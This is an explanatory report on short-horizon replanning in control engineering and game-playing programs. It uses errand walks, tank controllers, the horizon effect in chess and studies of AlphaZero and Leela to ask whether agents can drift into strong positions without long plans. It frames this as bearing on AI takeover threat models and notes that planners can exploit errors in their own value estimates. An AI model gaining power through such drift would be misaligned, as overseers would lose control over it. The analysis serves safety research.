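# Short-horizon replanning and opportunism: can an agent reach a strong position without a long plan?

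## What it means to replan a few steps at a time

In short-horizon replanning, an agent looks a few steps ahead, takes one step, and then looks ahead again from its new position. The agent may be a person, a piece of control software or a game-playing program. Operators of chemical plants and oil refineries have used the method since the 1980s under the name model predictive control, and chess and backgammon programs work in a similar way. The agent never has a plan for reaching a distant position, but it may still reach one, and that position may be a strong one. Whether an agent can do this without aiming for that position matters in several fields, including AI safety, where some researchers hold that an AI takeover would require long-term strategy.

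### The terms, on an afternoon of errands

A woman, for example, has a free afternoon and a list of errands in a town whose streets form a grid. At each corner she can walk one block north, south, east or west. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which has four parts. States describe everything that affects what happens next, including the corner she is standing on, the errands left, the time and the bags in her hands. Actions are the moves she can make. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given her current state and action. If roadworks block a street one time in ten, walking north takes her to the next corner with probability 0.9 and leaves her where she was with probability 0.1. Rewards are points for what she gets done, such as one for each errand.

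A traveler could write out every turn before leaving home. This is an open-loop plan, in which she chooses the whole sequence of actions at the start and carries it out regardless of what happens on the way. A closed-loop agent chooses each action only after observing the current state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might be in.

Receding-horizon planning is one kind of closed-loop planning. The walker plans the best three blocks from her current corner, walks the first, discards the other two, and plans three blocks again from the next corner. Her lookahead, the number of future steps she explicitly simulates before acting, is three. Keviczky's 2006 Caltech lecture, *Receding Horizon Control*, describes the method as solving a short open-loop problem at every instant, starting from the current state. Each of her three-block plans is therefore open-loop,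 but she follows only its first move. Grüne points out in *Dynamic Programming, Optimal Control and Model Predictive Control* that the result is still a policy, because her move depends only on her current state, even though the policy can't be written as a formula.

Three blocks ahead, most of the afternoon is still to come, and she needs some way to account for it. A value estimate does this: it is a score for a position that stands in for everything beyond the lookahead. At each corner she picks the three-block walk with the largest total

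r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + E(s₃),

where r₁ to r₃ are the rewards along the way, s₃ is the state at the end and E is the value estimate. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the same scheme for any number of steps. Control engineers minimise costs where others maximise rewards, so in his version E is a terminal cost.

The best possible E is the optimal value, V(s): the total future reward she could obtain from state s by acting perfectly from there on. In a world without chance it satisfies the Bellman equation,

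V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + V(s′) ],

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The equation means that someone who knew V exactly would need to look only one step ahead. She would compare four neighbouring corners, take the best, and never make a mistake. Keviczky notes the catch, which is that anyone who already had the optimal value would have no need to search at all. In practice people use something rougher. One common substitute is a rollout, which scores a position by simulating play from it with a simple fixed policy. For the errands, she might imagine going always to the nearest shop on her list from a given corner until closing time, and count what she would finish.

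A strong position is a state from which an agent could achieve many different goals. This report uses "power" in the same sense. In the town, she is in a strong position in the market square at one o'clock, with money in her purse and every kind of shop within two blocks, even though standing there earns no points. A strong position may not be the most valuable one for a given purpose. If all she wants is medicine for the dog, the best place to be is outside the vet's, at the end of a lane with nothing else in it.

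### Opportunism is a different matter

Replanning often and seizing chances are different habits, though people who do one also seem to do the other. In planning research, the word "opportunistic" has a more specific history. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978) proposed one of the first models of opportunistic planning in *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, a RAND Corporation report for the US Office of Naval Research. The model is usually dated to 1979, when its journal version came out.

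Their evidence also came from errand planning. Five people planned a hypothetical day aloud for each of six versions of the task, producing thirty transcripts, one of which the report examines in detail. The planner, a college graduate, starts at a health club at 11:00, must collect his car by 5:30, and has more errands than time. He began with details, whereas earlier models assumed that a planner settles a complete outline first and then fills it in level by level. While looking for the nearest errand, he noticed that several others were in the southeast of the town and decided to head there. When the experimenter mentioned a restaurant and a flower shop he had overlooked, he switched to a plan with two clusters of errands. Then he realised that groceries bought early would rot, and he went back to the southeast plan.

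The model explains this zigzag with "specialists", small rules that each have a condition and an action. They share a record called the blackboard. When an entry there matches a specialist's condition, the specialist may add its own entry, and an executive component picks which specialist acts next. A low-level observation (these shops are close together) can therefore prompt a high-level decision (visit them as a group), and vice versa. The architecture came from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program. *Modeling Planning as an Incremental, Opportunistic Process* (Hayes-Roth, 1979) describes a computer simulation of the planning version.

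Two errands in the transcript are examples of opportunism. The planner had marked buying a gardening magazine and a dog toy as secondary. He added both because a short cut happened to pass the newsstand and the pet store was on the way to the appliance store. He later called them errands "that really we hadn't planned on".

His route also ended up in the southeast cluster, which Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth attribute to his sequencing errands one at a time rather than carrying out the high-level plan he had made for it. This is close to reaching a strong position without a long plan, but it is not a clean example. He had already named the southeast as a destination, he had a map in front of him throughout, and Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth say that their model goes considerably beyond the data. They speculate that opportunistic planning suits complex and uncertain tasks, because the planner doesn't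 have to keep one integrated plan in order at every moment, and that it may produce better plans. They grant that working from the top down is more orderly and may put less load on memory.

All of this planning took place before the man left the health club. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth model only planning, which they separate from control, the later stage of monitoring and guiding the plan's execution. In *Noticing Opportunities in a Rich Environment*, Brand and Birnbaum (1990) emphasize the outside world, saying that opportunistic planning takes a talent for noticing when conditions there allow a plan to be used. From here on, opportunism means taking a useful opening when it appears, without having planned to create it. This definition fits both accounts.

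Replanning, by contrast, concerns when an agent revises its decisions. An agent can be opportunistic without replanning. The man in the transcript, for example, could have written down his finished schedule, including the newsstand and pet store, and followed it exactly. An agent can also replan constantly without being opportunistic, like a courier who recomputes the fastest route to one address at every corner but ignores any opportunities she passes.

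### When replanning can help at all

Replanning gains nothing if the woman knows the town completely, every move has a certain result, and she has unlimited time to think before leaving home. She can then find the best possible policy, the rule that gives the right move in every state, and run it forward in her head. She notes the move the policy gives at her front door, works out which corner it leads to, notes the move it gives there, and so on to the end of the afternoon. Boedecker and Diehl use this forward simulation in *Dynamic Programming*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Freiburg, to turn an optimal policy into an optimal sequence of actions. Because nothing is uncertain, following that sequence blindly takes her through the same corners as following the policy. The best open-loop plan is therefore at least as good as the best policy, and it can't be better, because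 a closed-loop agent can always ignore what it sees and follow a list.

Replanning halfway would not help her either. Grüne states that when a sequence of actions is optimal, the actions remaining at any point are optimal for the state reached by then.

So replanning can only help if one of those assumptions fails. The clearest case is uncertain outcomes. If roadworks block each street one time in ten, a walker following a written list of 20 moves stays on route only if all 20 succeed, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. After the first failure, every later instruction applies to the wrong corner. A closed-loop walker sees that she has not moved and tries again.

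New information can matter even when every move works as intended. Suppose the town has two bakeries at opposite ends, only one is open today, and a notice halfway along her route shows which one. An open-loop plan must commit to a bakery before she sees the notice, so it succeeds half the time, while a closed-loop agent reads the notice and succeeds every time.

Limited search is the subtlest of the three. Even in a perfectly known and predictable town, a walker who can think only three blocks ahead will still change her mind, because each block she walks lets her consider corners that were too far ahead before. Keviczky stresses that the path a receding-horizon controller predicts differs from the path it follows, even with a perfect model and no disturbances. Changing course this way doesn't always help, because a walker with a poor value estimate can go back and forth between two corners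 that each look better from the other. Engineers therefore impose a condition on the terminal cost to keep the controlled system stable.

### A strong position twenty steps away

Limited search greatly reduces the number of move sequences an agent has to check. Suppose the market square is 20 blocks from the woman's front door and she has four possible actions at each step. An exhaustive search has to cover 4²⁰ sequences, about 1.1 trillion. A replanner that looks three steps ahead covers 4³ = 64 sequences at each corner, or 20 × 64 = 1,280 over 20 corners, which is fewer by a factor of more than 800 million.

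The first number overstates the difficulty of this town, because many sequences of moves lead to the same corner and an open grid has only 841 corners within 20 blocks. Dynamic programming, the method behind the Bellman equation, avoids repeated work by going through states instead of sequences. But a state also includes which errands are done. With ten errands, the 841 corners become up to about 861,000 states, and each further errand doubles that number. Grüne and others call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Dynamic programming keeps exact information about the future, in the form of the optimal value, but has to solve many problems to get it. Model predictive control approximates that information or leaves it out, so it needs less computation but doesn't guarantee an exact optimum.

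The 1,280 sequences get the walker to the square only if each position on the way has a better-scored position within three blocks, and if the better scores lead toward the square. The score may dip for a block or two, since she can see past a dip of that length. If it has to fall for longer than her lookahead before it rises again, no three-block walk ends anywhere better than where she already is, so she stalls and hovers around the same few corners, even though an exhaustive search would have found the way across.

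The figure of 1,280 also leaves out the work of obtaining the value estimate. If she scores each end point by a rollout of 20 imagined moves, the total comes to 25,600 moves, which is still very little. Learning to score end points from experience can take much more work. Bertsekas divides such systems into off-line training, which produces the value estimate, and on-line play, which does the lookahead when a decision is due. The count covers only on-line play, so it omits the ten years in town that let a resident score a corner at a glance. A perfect estimate would cut the search to one step per decision and 20 × 4 = 80 comparisons in total, but producing that estimate would mean solving the whole problem beforehand. A small search is therefore weak evidence that an agent had little foresight.

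### Where the foresight sits

Suppose the three-step replanner scores each corner by the number of shops within two blocks. In a town where shops grow steadily denser toward the market square, she walks right to it. But if a wide park lies across her route, the next corner with a higher score may be six blocks away, beyond the reach of her three-step plan, so she stops at the edge of the park. There are three ways to get her moving again.

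She could look six steps ahead instead of three, which is far enough to reach the other side of the park. That means checking 20 × 4⁶ = 81,920 sequences, many times more than before but still far fewer than a trillion. Or she could keep looking three steps ahead and use a better score, such as the walking distance to the square along the actual streets. That distance shrinks with every block she walks toward the square, so the park never stalls her. But someone has to know already that the square is worth going to and measure the way there. Alternatively, the council could put kiosks along the path through the park. The old score would then rise every block or two, and her original three-step search would get her across.

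Foresight can therefore come from the search, the value estimate or the structure of the environment, and we can't tell from the walker's arrival at the square which of them supplied it. The division between search and value estimate is partly a matter of convention. Bertsekas observes that looking several steps ahead is equivalent to looking one step ahead with a better estimate that incorporates the remaining steps of search. The environment's contribution is easier to overlook because we don't count the environment as part of the agent. Streets that funnel people toward a square reduce the planning needed to reach it.

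An agent drifts into a strong position when it gets there through locally chosen steps, none of them chosen as part of a represented plan to get there. On the 20-block walk, the square is more than three blocks away for the first 17 moves, so the walker considers no sequence that contains it. Her search includes the square only for the last three moves, and even then only as a corner with a high score. If the score is a count of nearby shops, nothing in her head refers to the square until she is almost there. If the score is distance to the square, her search still leaves the square out for 17 moves, but her value estimate includes it from the start, so calling her arrival drift would be misleading.

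For each real system, the question is whether it can drift into a strong position that its search never represented. If it does, a second question is whether its value estimate already encoded that position or its environment happened to lead it there.

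## Model predictive control in engineering

Engineers use receding-horizon planning to hold machinery at a target, and they can often prove whether a given controller will get there. Take a tank of liquid that should stay at 80 degrees. Once a minute, say, the controller goes through these steps:

1. Measure the current state, which here is the temperature.
2. Use a model of the tank to find the cheapest sequence of N heater settings. The total includes a cost for each of the N steps (for distance from 80 degrees and for power used) and a terminal cost for the temperature at the end.
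3. Apply the first setting, discard the other N − 1, and start again a minute later.

Bertsekas traces the idea to the 1960s and 1970s, when it was part of the folklore of optimal control and operations research. Chemical engineers were applying it at about the same time and gave it the name "model predictive control". Keviczky gives two reasons why it suited their plants. Controllers there update rarely, sometimes hours apart, so slow computers had time to finish the optimisation. Efficient operation also tends to push a plant to its temperature and pressure limits, which an optimiser can take into account directly. Computers are now much faster, and Grüne notes that numerical routines sometimes solve these problems within a few milliseconds.

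### Paths predicted and paths taken

The smallest useful example has a single number x for its state, the distance from the target. Left alone, the distance doubles at every step. The controller can add a correction u, so the next state is

x′ = 2x + u,

and each step costs x² + u². Suppose the controller looks three steps ahead and has no terminal cost. From x = 1, its cheapest plan goes to 0.5, stays at 0.5, and then returns to 1. The plan ends badly because the final position costs nothing, so a correction in the last step would be wasted effort.

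However, the controller carries out only the first move of each plan. From 0.5 it makes a new plan, which goes to 0.25, stays there, and returns to 0.5. The actual path is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on toward zero, even though every plan ends as far from the target as it began. The model is perfect and nothing disturbs the system, so the difference between the plans and the actual path comes entirely from replanning.

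Replanning can also drive a system away from its target. Keviczky gives an example with two numbers in its state:

x₁′ = 2x₁ + x₂
x₂′ = 3x₂ + u.

Both state variables, x₁ and x₂, grow without control. The control u acts directly only on x₂, so a correction to x₁ arrives one step late. The controller minimizes the sum of x₁² + x₂² + u² over the steps in its plan, plus a terminal term x₁² + x₂². Keviczky lists this controller as unstable with a horizon of N = 2 steps and stable with N = 3. At N = 2, the state diverges even though the controller finds the optimal two-step plan every time.

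The exact threshold is uncertain. Solving the system as printed gives a long-run growth factor of 1.65 per step at N = 2, 1.21 at N = 3 and 0.76 at N = 4. The state shrinks only when this factor is below 1, so by this calculation the system becomes stable at N = 4, though the lecture may count the horizon differently by one. Either way, one extra step of lookahead changes the system from unstable to stable. Keviczky explains that stability concerns behavior over infinite time, so a plan can be optimal over a few steps without making the system stable.

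### What a terminal cost has to get right

A longer horizon is one remedy, and a better terminal cost is another. Go back to the one-number system, cut the lookahead to a single step, and add a terminal cost of Px², where P is a number the engineer chooses. The controller now picks u to minimise

x² + u² + P(2x + u)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2Px/(1 + P), so each step multiplies the state by 2/(1 + P). With P = 0 the controller does nothing and the distance doubles at each step, while with P = 5 it shrinks to a third. The state stays constant at P = 1 and shrinks only when P is larger.

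The best P is the one for which Px² equals the true cost of all future steps under perfect control. The Bellman equation then becomes

P = 1 + 4P/(1 + P),

which simplifies to P² − 4P − 1 = 0. Its positive solution is P = 2 + √5, or about 4.24.

Bertsekas gives a test for rougher terminal costs, known as a Lyapunov condition. The terminal cost at every state must be at least as large as the best available sum of one step's cost and the terminal cost at the next state:

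E(x) ≥ min over u of [ g(x, u) + E(x′) ],

where g is the cost of a step and E is the terminal cost. A one-step controller chooses exactly the u that attains this minimum. If the condition holds, E therefore falls at every step by at least the cost just paid. E can't fall below zero, so the total cost stays finite and, in this example, the state has to approach the target.

For the one-number system, the condition is P ≥ 1 + 4P/(1 + P), which holds when P is at least 2 + √5. At P = 5 the right-hand side is 4.33, so the condition holds. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. At P = 4 the right-hand side is 4.2, so the condition fails, but the controller still multiplies the distance by 0.4 at each step and is stable.

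| P | State after one step from x = 1 | Total cost from x = 1 | Lyapunov condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | infinite | fails |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | fails |
| 2 | 0.67 | 5.00 | fails |
| 4 | 0.40 | 4.238 | fails |
| 2 + √5 | 0.38 | 4.236 | holds exactly |
| 5 | 0.33 | 4.250 | holds |
| very large | close to 0 | close to 5.00 | holds |

The estimate P = 4 is almost 6 percent too low, but the controller's total cost is only about 0.05 percent above the optimum. Bertsekas explains this by showing that one-step lookahead is equivalent to one step of Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, applied to the Bellman equation. Close to the solution, the excess cost shrinks roughly with the square of the error in the estimate.

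Setting P too low is more dangerous than setting it too high, so pessimism about the future is safer here than optimism. A value below 1 lets the state run away, whereas a value that is far too high at worst makes the controller correct too hard, which raises the objective value by at most 18 percent.

Setting P = 5 is the same as scoring each position by a rollout of the crude rule u = −2x, which removes the whole error in one move at a cost of x² + 4x² = 5x². From x = 1, the resulting controller has a cost of 4.25, compared with 5 for the crude rule. Bertsekas shows that a rollout of any stable policy satisfies the Lyapunov condition, so an engineer who already has a crude but stable controller can use its rollout cost as the terminal cost.

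Older designs were stricter and required every plan to end exactly at the target, a method Keviczky credits to Kwon and Pearson in 1977. According to Grüne, conditions on the terminal cost became the standard assumption for controllers of this type after a survey published in 2000.

Lookahead can make up for a poor terminal cost. In the one-number system, each extra step of search replaces P with 1 + 4P/(1 + P). Starting from P = 0, this gives 1, 3, 4 and 4.2. The three-step controller with no terminal cost, which halved the distance each time, therefore behaves exactly like a one-step controller with P = 3.

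Grüne also gives a general formula for how long the horizon must be to guarantee convergence without a terminal cost. For this system, the formula requires seven steps, although three are enough. Such guarantees tend to be conservative because they must hold for every system that meets their assumptions.

### The exchange rate between search and evaluation

A more general bound covers problems that are less tidy than this one. Suppose that a reward k steps away counts for αᵏ times as much as an immediate one. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. Let ε be the largest error that the value estimate makes at any state. An agent with a perfect model and a lookahead of L steps then loses, compared with perfect play, at most

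2αᴸ/(1 − α) × ε.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the bound for L = 1 in *TD-M(PC)²*. It holds because the estimate may be too high by ε for the chosen next state and too low by ε for the best one, so one bad choice can lose up to 2ε, discounted by one step. The agent may make the same mistake at every later step, and adding up those discounted losses gives the factor 1/(1 − α). Each extra step of lookahead shrinks the error by a factor of α before the agent uses the estimate to choose.

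With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 18ε at L = 1 and about 7ε at L = 10. Those nine extra steps of search improve the guarantee as much as cutting the estimate's error by 61 percent would. To halve the bound, a designer can either halve the error or add about seven steps of lookahead. With four actions available at each step, an exhaustive search seven steps deeper checks 16,384 times as many sequences. A better estimate avoids that deeper search but takes more work beforehand.

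Each extra step of lookahead reduces the bound by a smaller fraction as distant rewards matter more. With α = 0.99, going from one step to ten lowers the bound only from 198ε to about 181ε. When the reward is hundreds of steps away, a short search therefore adds little to the guarantee, and nearly all of the foresight has to come from the estimate or from the environment.

This bound describes the worst case, and real losses can be far smaller. Bertsekas notes that when there are finitely many states and actions and α is below 1, a long enough lookahead gives perfect play however bad the estimate is, so the loss can be zero even though the bound never is.

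A perfect model is also a strong assumption. In *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020) derive a separate bound that allows for errors in the model, the value estimate and the optimisation. They set out to show that looking several steps ahead withstands some of these errors better than looking one step ahead. However, a longer search relies less on the value estimate but more on the model, and a learned model's errors build up as the simulated path gets longer.

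### A controller that learns its value estimate

Until recently, engineers usually had to work out the terminal cost by hand, but many current controllers learn it from experience. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) describes one such controller, PL-MPC, which looks three steps ahead and replans after every action. The researchers tested it on simulated humanoid robots and on a real robot arm.

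PL-MPC uses one neural network to compress the robot's observations into a short list of numbers, another to predict how that list changes after an action, and a third to predict the immediate reward. A group of value networks estimates the reward to come after the third step. At each moment the planner samples many three-action sequences, scores each by its predicted rewards plus the value estimate at the end, and then samples new sequences similar to those that scored well.

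Learning in this way creates a loop in which the planner's actions produce the data that trains the value networks, and the value networks influence the planner's next actions. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) point out in *EfficientTDMPC* that a planner can exploit errors in its model and value estimate, because a search for the highest score tends to find sequences whose value the networks overestimate. Boyalakuntla and colleagues address this by subtracting a penalty wherever the value networks' estimates differ. They also train those networks on runs of up to three observed rewards, and give more weight to actions from successful episodes when training the network that proposes candidate plans.

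Boyalakuntla and colleagues compared PL-MPC with the controller it builds on, introduced by Lin and colleagues, on 13 simulated humanoid tasks. PL-MPC had the higher average score on eight and the lower on five. Its largest gain was on a difficult balancing task, where it averaged 387 and the older controller 98, against a reference score of 800. PL-MPC stayed balanced for the full 1,000 steps in 19 percent of evaluation episodes, and the older controller never did. But the average covers only three training runs, of which the best succeeded about half the time and the other two mostly failed. On a running task, PL-MPC averaged 658 and the older controller 852.

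In the hardware test, a robot arm trained only in simulation had to fit a wrench over a nut. PL-MPC succeeded in 23 of 31 trials and the older controller in 19. With so few trials, the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference could be chance. The task does show why replanning is useful, because contact can turn the nut and make the angle in the old plan wrong.

The balancing task is more informative about foresight. When PL-MPC succeeds, it stays upright for 1,000 steps while simulating at most three steps ahead. Much of the remaining foresight comes from its value networks, which learned from up to three million steps of practice. The penalty for disagreement affects only how the planner scores the end of its three-step plans, but when Boyalakuntla and colleagues removed it, the success rate on this task fell to zero. This evidence is only suggestive, because each version had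 just three training runs.

Evers and colleagues doubled the lookahead of a related controller from three steps to six. They also changed the scoring so that the planner evaluates a candidate sequence after each of the six steps and averages the results. A sequence that looks good only at the end therefore scores poorly. With these and other changes, the controller matched its predecessor's final performance using 57 percent fewer steps of experience. The longer lookahead probably accounts for only a small part of this, because it improved performance mildly even when combined with two practical changes to the training process. The larger gains came after Evers and colleagues added the averaging and replaced the single model with a set of four.

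Without a good value estimate, short lookahead can fail when an agent must first move away from its goal. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) considers robots that plan toward an image of the goal, with no learned policy to guide them. These planners get trapped in greedy solutions on such tasks, and their prediction errors accumulate on long ones. The paper proposes planning at several timescales at once, which restores some of the missing foresight.

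### A fixed target and nobody in the way

The tank at 80 degrees is an easy case for a short-sighted agent because its designer has chosen the target in advance, and the cost of every step measures the distance to it. The three-step controller from earlier makes no plan that ends at zero, but the cost x² directs it toward zero at every moment. A set-point is a state that somebody wanted, which does not necessarily make it a strong position. A plant running at the edge of its permitted pressure may have fewer options than one running well inside the limit.

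In economic model predictive control, the controller has no set-point and instead minimizes a cost such as energy use or lost output. Grüne shows that, under certain conditions, such a controller still brings the system close to the most economical steady state and keeps it there, even with no terminal cost. A long optimal plan spends most of its time near that state but in general does not end there, because it leaves out any costs after its horizon. The controller replans before it reaches the last part of the plan, so the system stays near the steady state.

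This is closer to drift, since no one has written the destination into the cost function. It isn't a pure case, because a long enough plan passes near the steady state, and to that extent the search represents it. The result also requires a horizon long enough to bring the controller close, and the system and its cost function must satisfy a condition called strict dissipativity. Roughly, this means that operating away from the best steady state always adds to the cost, after accounting for anything the system has stored and can use later. The controller therefore reaches the steady state in large part because of the system it controls.

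None of these systems faces an opponent trying to make the controller fail. The liquid in the tank responds to the heater in the same way whatever the controller plans to do next, so a good prediction stays good. A gust of wind or a bad sensor reading may expose a flaw in the terminal cost, but only by accident. An opponent can look for the flaw and steer toward it, so a plan has to hold up against every possible reply. Bertsekas makes a similar distinction when he compares these controllers with the chess and Go program AlphaZero, which trains on the assumption that its opponent is adversarial. He writes that its design would be closer to model predictive control if it faced a known opponent whose moves it could predict perfectly.

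## Backgammon, Go and chess programs

A chess program works much like the controllers described above, except that it must also search through its opponent's replies. Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, trace the design to a 1950 paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon. Nobody can search every line of chess to the end of the game, so Shannon proposed that a program look a few moves ahead, score the positions it reaches, and play the move with the best score after the opponent's strongest replies. All the major chess programs still do this.

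### How the programs choose a move

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, searches very little. After rolling the dice, it lists every legal move, often about 20, and a neural network scores each resulting position by how well the game is likely to turn out. The simplest version plays the highest-scoring move and starts again on its next turn.

A version with two-step lookahead also considers the opponent's replies. Two dice can produce 21 distinct rolls, so with 20 plays per roll the program has to score 420 positions for each candidate move, or 8,400 for all 20 candidate moves. Bertsekas explains that lookahead in backgammon stays short because the dice make the search grow quickly. The 1996 version used rollouts instead. From each candidate position, it simulated many games with its one-step player moving for both sides, stopped each after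 a number of moves, and averaged the network's scores for the final positions.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It looks much further ahead, but only along selected lines, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Its neural network has two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't scored yet. At each position along the way, it takes the move with the largest

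Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the move's probability according to the policy output, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. A likely move with P = 0.5 and 60 tries gets a bonus of 0.08 added to its average value. An unlikely move with P = 0.05 and a single try gets a bonus of 0.25. The search therefore picks the unlikely move over the likely one unless the likely move's average value is more than 0.17 higher. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often, waits for the reply, and searches again from the new position.

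### How the result of a game reaches a single position

Both networks learned from self-play, in which a program plays both sides of a game and then adjusts its network. TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning, which moves the score of each position toward that of the next one, and that of the last position toward the actual result.

For example, suppose a game passes through positions A, B and C and ends in a win, which counts as 1. All three positions start with a score of 0.5, and each adjustment moves a position's score halfway to the score that follows it. If the program plays the same game repeatedly, C rises to 0.75 after the first game and B rises to 0.625 after the second. A doesn't change until the third game, when it rises to 0.5625. The effect of the win reaches back one more position with each game. Tesauro's full method could speed this up by passing part of each correction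 to earlier positions.

AlphaZero's training uses the final result directly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the procedure for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. After each self-play game, training adjusts the value output for every position in the game toward the final result. If White wins on move 60, the position after move 20 counts as a win for White, even if Black only lost because of a blunder on move 50. One such label is weak evidence of how good the position is, but over a very large number of games, the network's score for a position approaches the average result of positions like it.

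Training also adjusts the policy output toward the share of visits the search gave each move. The search usually finds better moves than the policy output alone, so the policy output improves, and the next round of searches starts from better suggestions.

A trained network can therefore score a position highly because similar positions led to wins 40 moves later, even though the program examines few or none of those moves during play.

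### Gaining ground without calculating the win

In chess, positional play means making moves that improve a position without winning anything immediately. Shannon's 1950 paper shows how a short search can produce it. His sample scoring formula gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. It also adds 0.1 for each legal move a player has in excess of the opponent's total, so ten extra moves are worth as much as a pawn.

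When there is nothing to capture, a program with this formula chooses moves that open lines for its rooks and bishops. After 20 such moves, its pieces may control most of the board, and its three-move search starts to find captures. The program did not calculate the resulting win in advance. Space in chess and territory in Go can build up similarly, with each move adding a little to the score.

The search itself fits the definition of drift. A position with more available moves is also stronger in the sense used here, because the player can pursue more plans from it. But Shannon included mobility in the formula because chess players already knew that it tends to help, so much of the foresight was in the value estimate from the start. AlphaZero had no hand-written mobility term, and its network learned from game results which positions are promising. It wasn't trained to keep its options open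 for their own sake, so it can give up mobility or material when similar positions have tended to lead to wins.

The environment helps less here than in the town, where the streets could lead the walker to the market square. A chess opponent tries to block the program's progress. Backgammon is a partial exception, because pieces move only forward unless the other player hits them. Even two very weak players therefore finish their games, so a program that trains by playing itself has results to learn from.

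### The horizon effect

Hans Berliner's 1973 paper *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* described the standard failure of short lookahead, which he called the horizon effect. A program that searches to a fixed depth ignores anything that happens later, so if it can delay a loss beyond that depth, it scores the position as if it had avoided the loss.

A small position, which is not Berliner's own, shows how it works:

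- White, to move, has a king on g1, a bishop on b3, and pawns on a2, c2, g5 and h4.
- Black has a king on h7 and pawns on b5 and c4.

Black's c-pawn attacks the bishop, which has no safe square. White's pawns block a2 and c2, and Black's b-pawn can capture on a4. White's best option is to take the pawn on c4 and let Black recapture, which loses a bishop worth 3 points for a pawn worth 1.

Now suppose that White is a program that looks at its own move and one reply, then counts the pieces. Pushing the g-pawn to g6 gives check. Black has to deal with the check, so the worst reply for White within the search is the king taking the pawn. White loses only 1 point in this line, and the bishop is still on the board when the search stops, so the program pushes the pawn.

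On the next turn the bishop is still trapped. The program finds that pushing the h-pawn to h5 also gives check, and it loses that pawn the same way. Then it runs out of checks and gives up the bishop for a pawn. It has lost 4 points in total instead of 2.

Replanning after every move doesn't help, because each new search stops at the same depth. A search of six half-moves (three by each player) would be deep enough to show that the checks save nothing, but a position with more delaying moves would need a deeper search. A better value estimate could also fix the problem. If the score deducted 2 points for a trapped bishop, the checks would not improve it, even in the original search of two half-moves. Bertsekas notes that AlphaZero uses a limited form of rollout at the end of its search to settle positions that are still changing quickly.

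### How much comes from the search

Bertsekas reports a current belief that long lookahead is the main reason for the success of the chess programs AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish. He thinks the trained networks also contributed, but probably less. As evidence, he points out that AlphaZero doesn't simply play the move its policy output recommends, because the network is too inaccurate. The full program plays much better than the network alone.

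AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published shortly before AlphaZero, was much stronger with search than without it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for the program with search and 3,055 for its network alone. On the Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as many points as the opponent. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

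Even so, the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, which used search and had a rating of 3,144. The comparison also doesn't measure how good the search would be without the trained network. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from moves that the search had selected, and the search used the network to choose which lines to examine, so their contributions are hard to separate.

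One chess program plays very well without explicit search during a game, but it learned from another program's extensive search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to score the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which produced 15 billion training examples. They then trained neural networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's scores. The resulting player did not match Stockfish perfectly, but it reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the chess website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

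Extra search can also improve programs that are already strong. Gundawar and colleagues built a player that adds one step of lookahead to an existing chess program. For each legal move, one copy of the program predicts the opponent's reply and another scores the position that follows. Their player beat the Stockfish programs it was built on by very large margins at fast time limits and by smaller margins at slower ones.

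Some of this gain may come from extra computation. With 30 legal moves, the method needs about 60 times as much computation as a single evaluation, though it takes only about twice as long when run in parallel. The method also considers only one reply to each move. Gundawar and colleagues warn that if the predicted reply is weak, the player can choose a catastrophic move.

The strongest programs now combine search with a neural network. Stockfish lost to AlphaZero in 2017, and its developers later added a neural network to its scoring function. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design raised Leela's playing strength by more than 100 Elo points, whereas a major release of a chess program rarely gains more than 50. Versions of Leela with this design have beaten Stockfish in major computer tournaments, although Monroe and colleagues write that Stockfish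 is still generally considered the strongest program. Leela's gain suggests that Bertsekas's ranking understates the network's importance, since a better network can still greatly strengthen a program that already searches deeply.

### Planning inside a network that doesn't search

A network that plays without search may still compute future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this on one of Leela's networks with search switched off. The network has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists over 15 layers before giving each legal move a probability.

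Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly so that the original solution worked less well. They ran the network on both positions, copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell. If the network uses future moves, the squares where those moves end should matter more than others.

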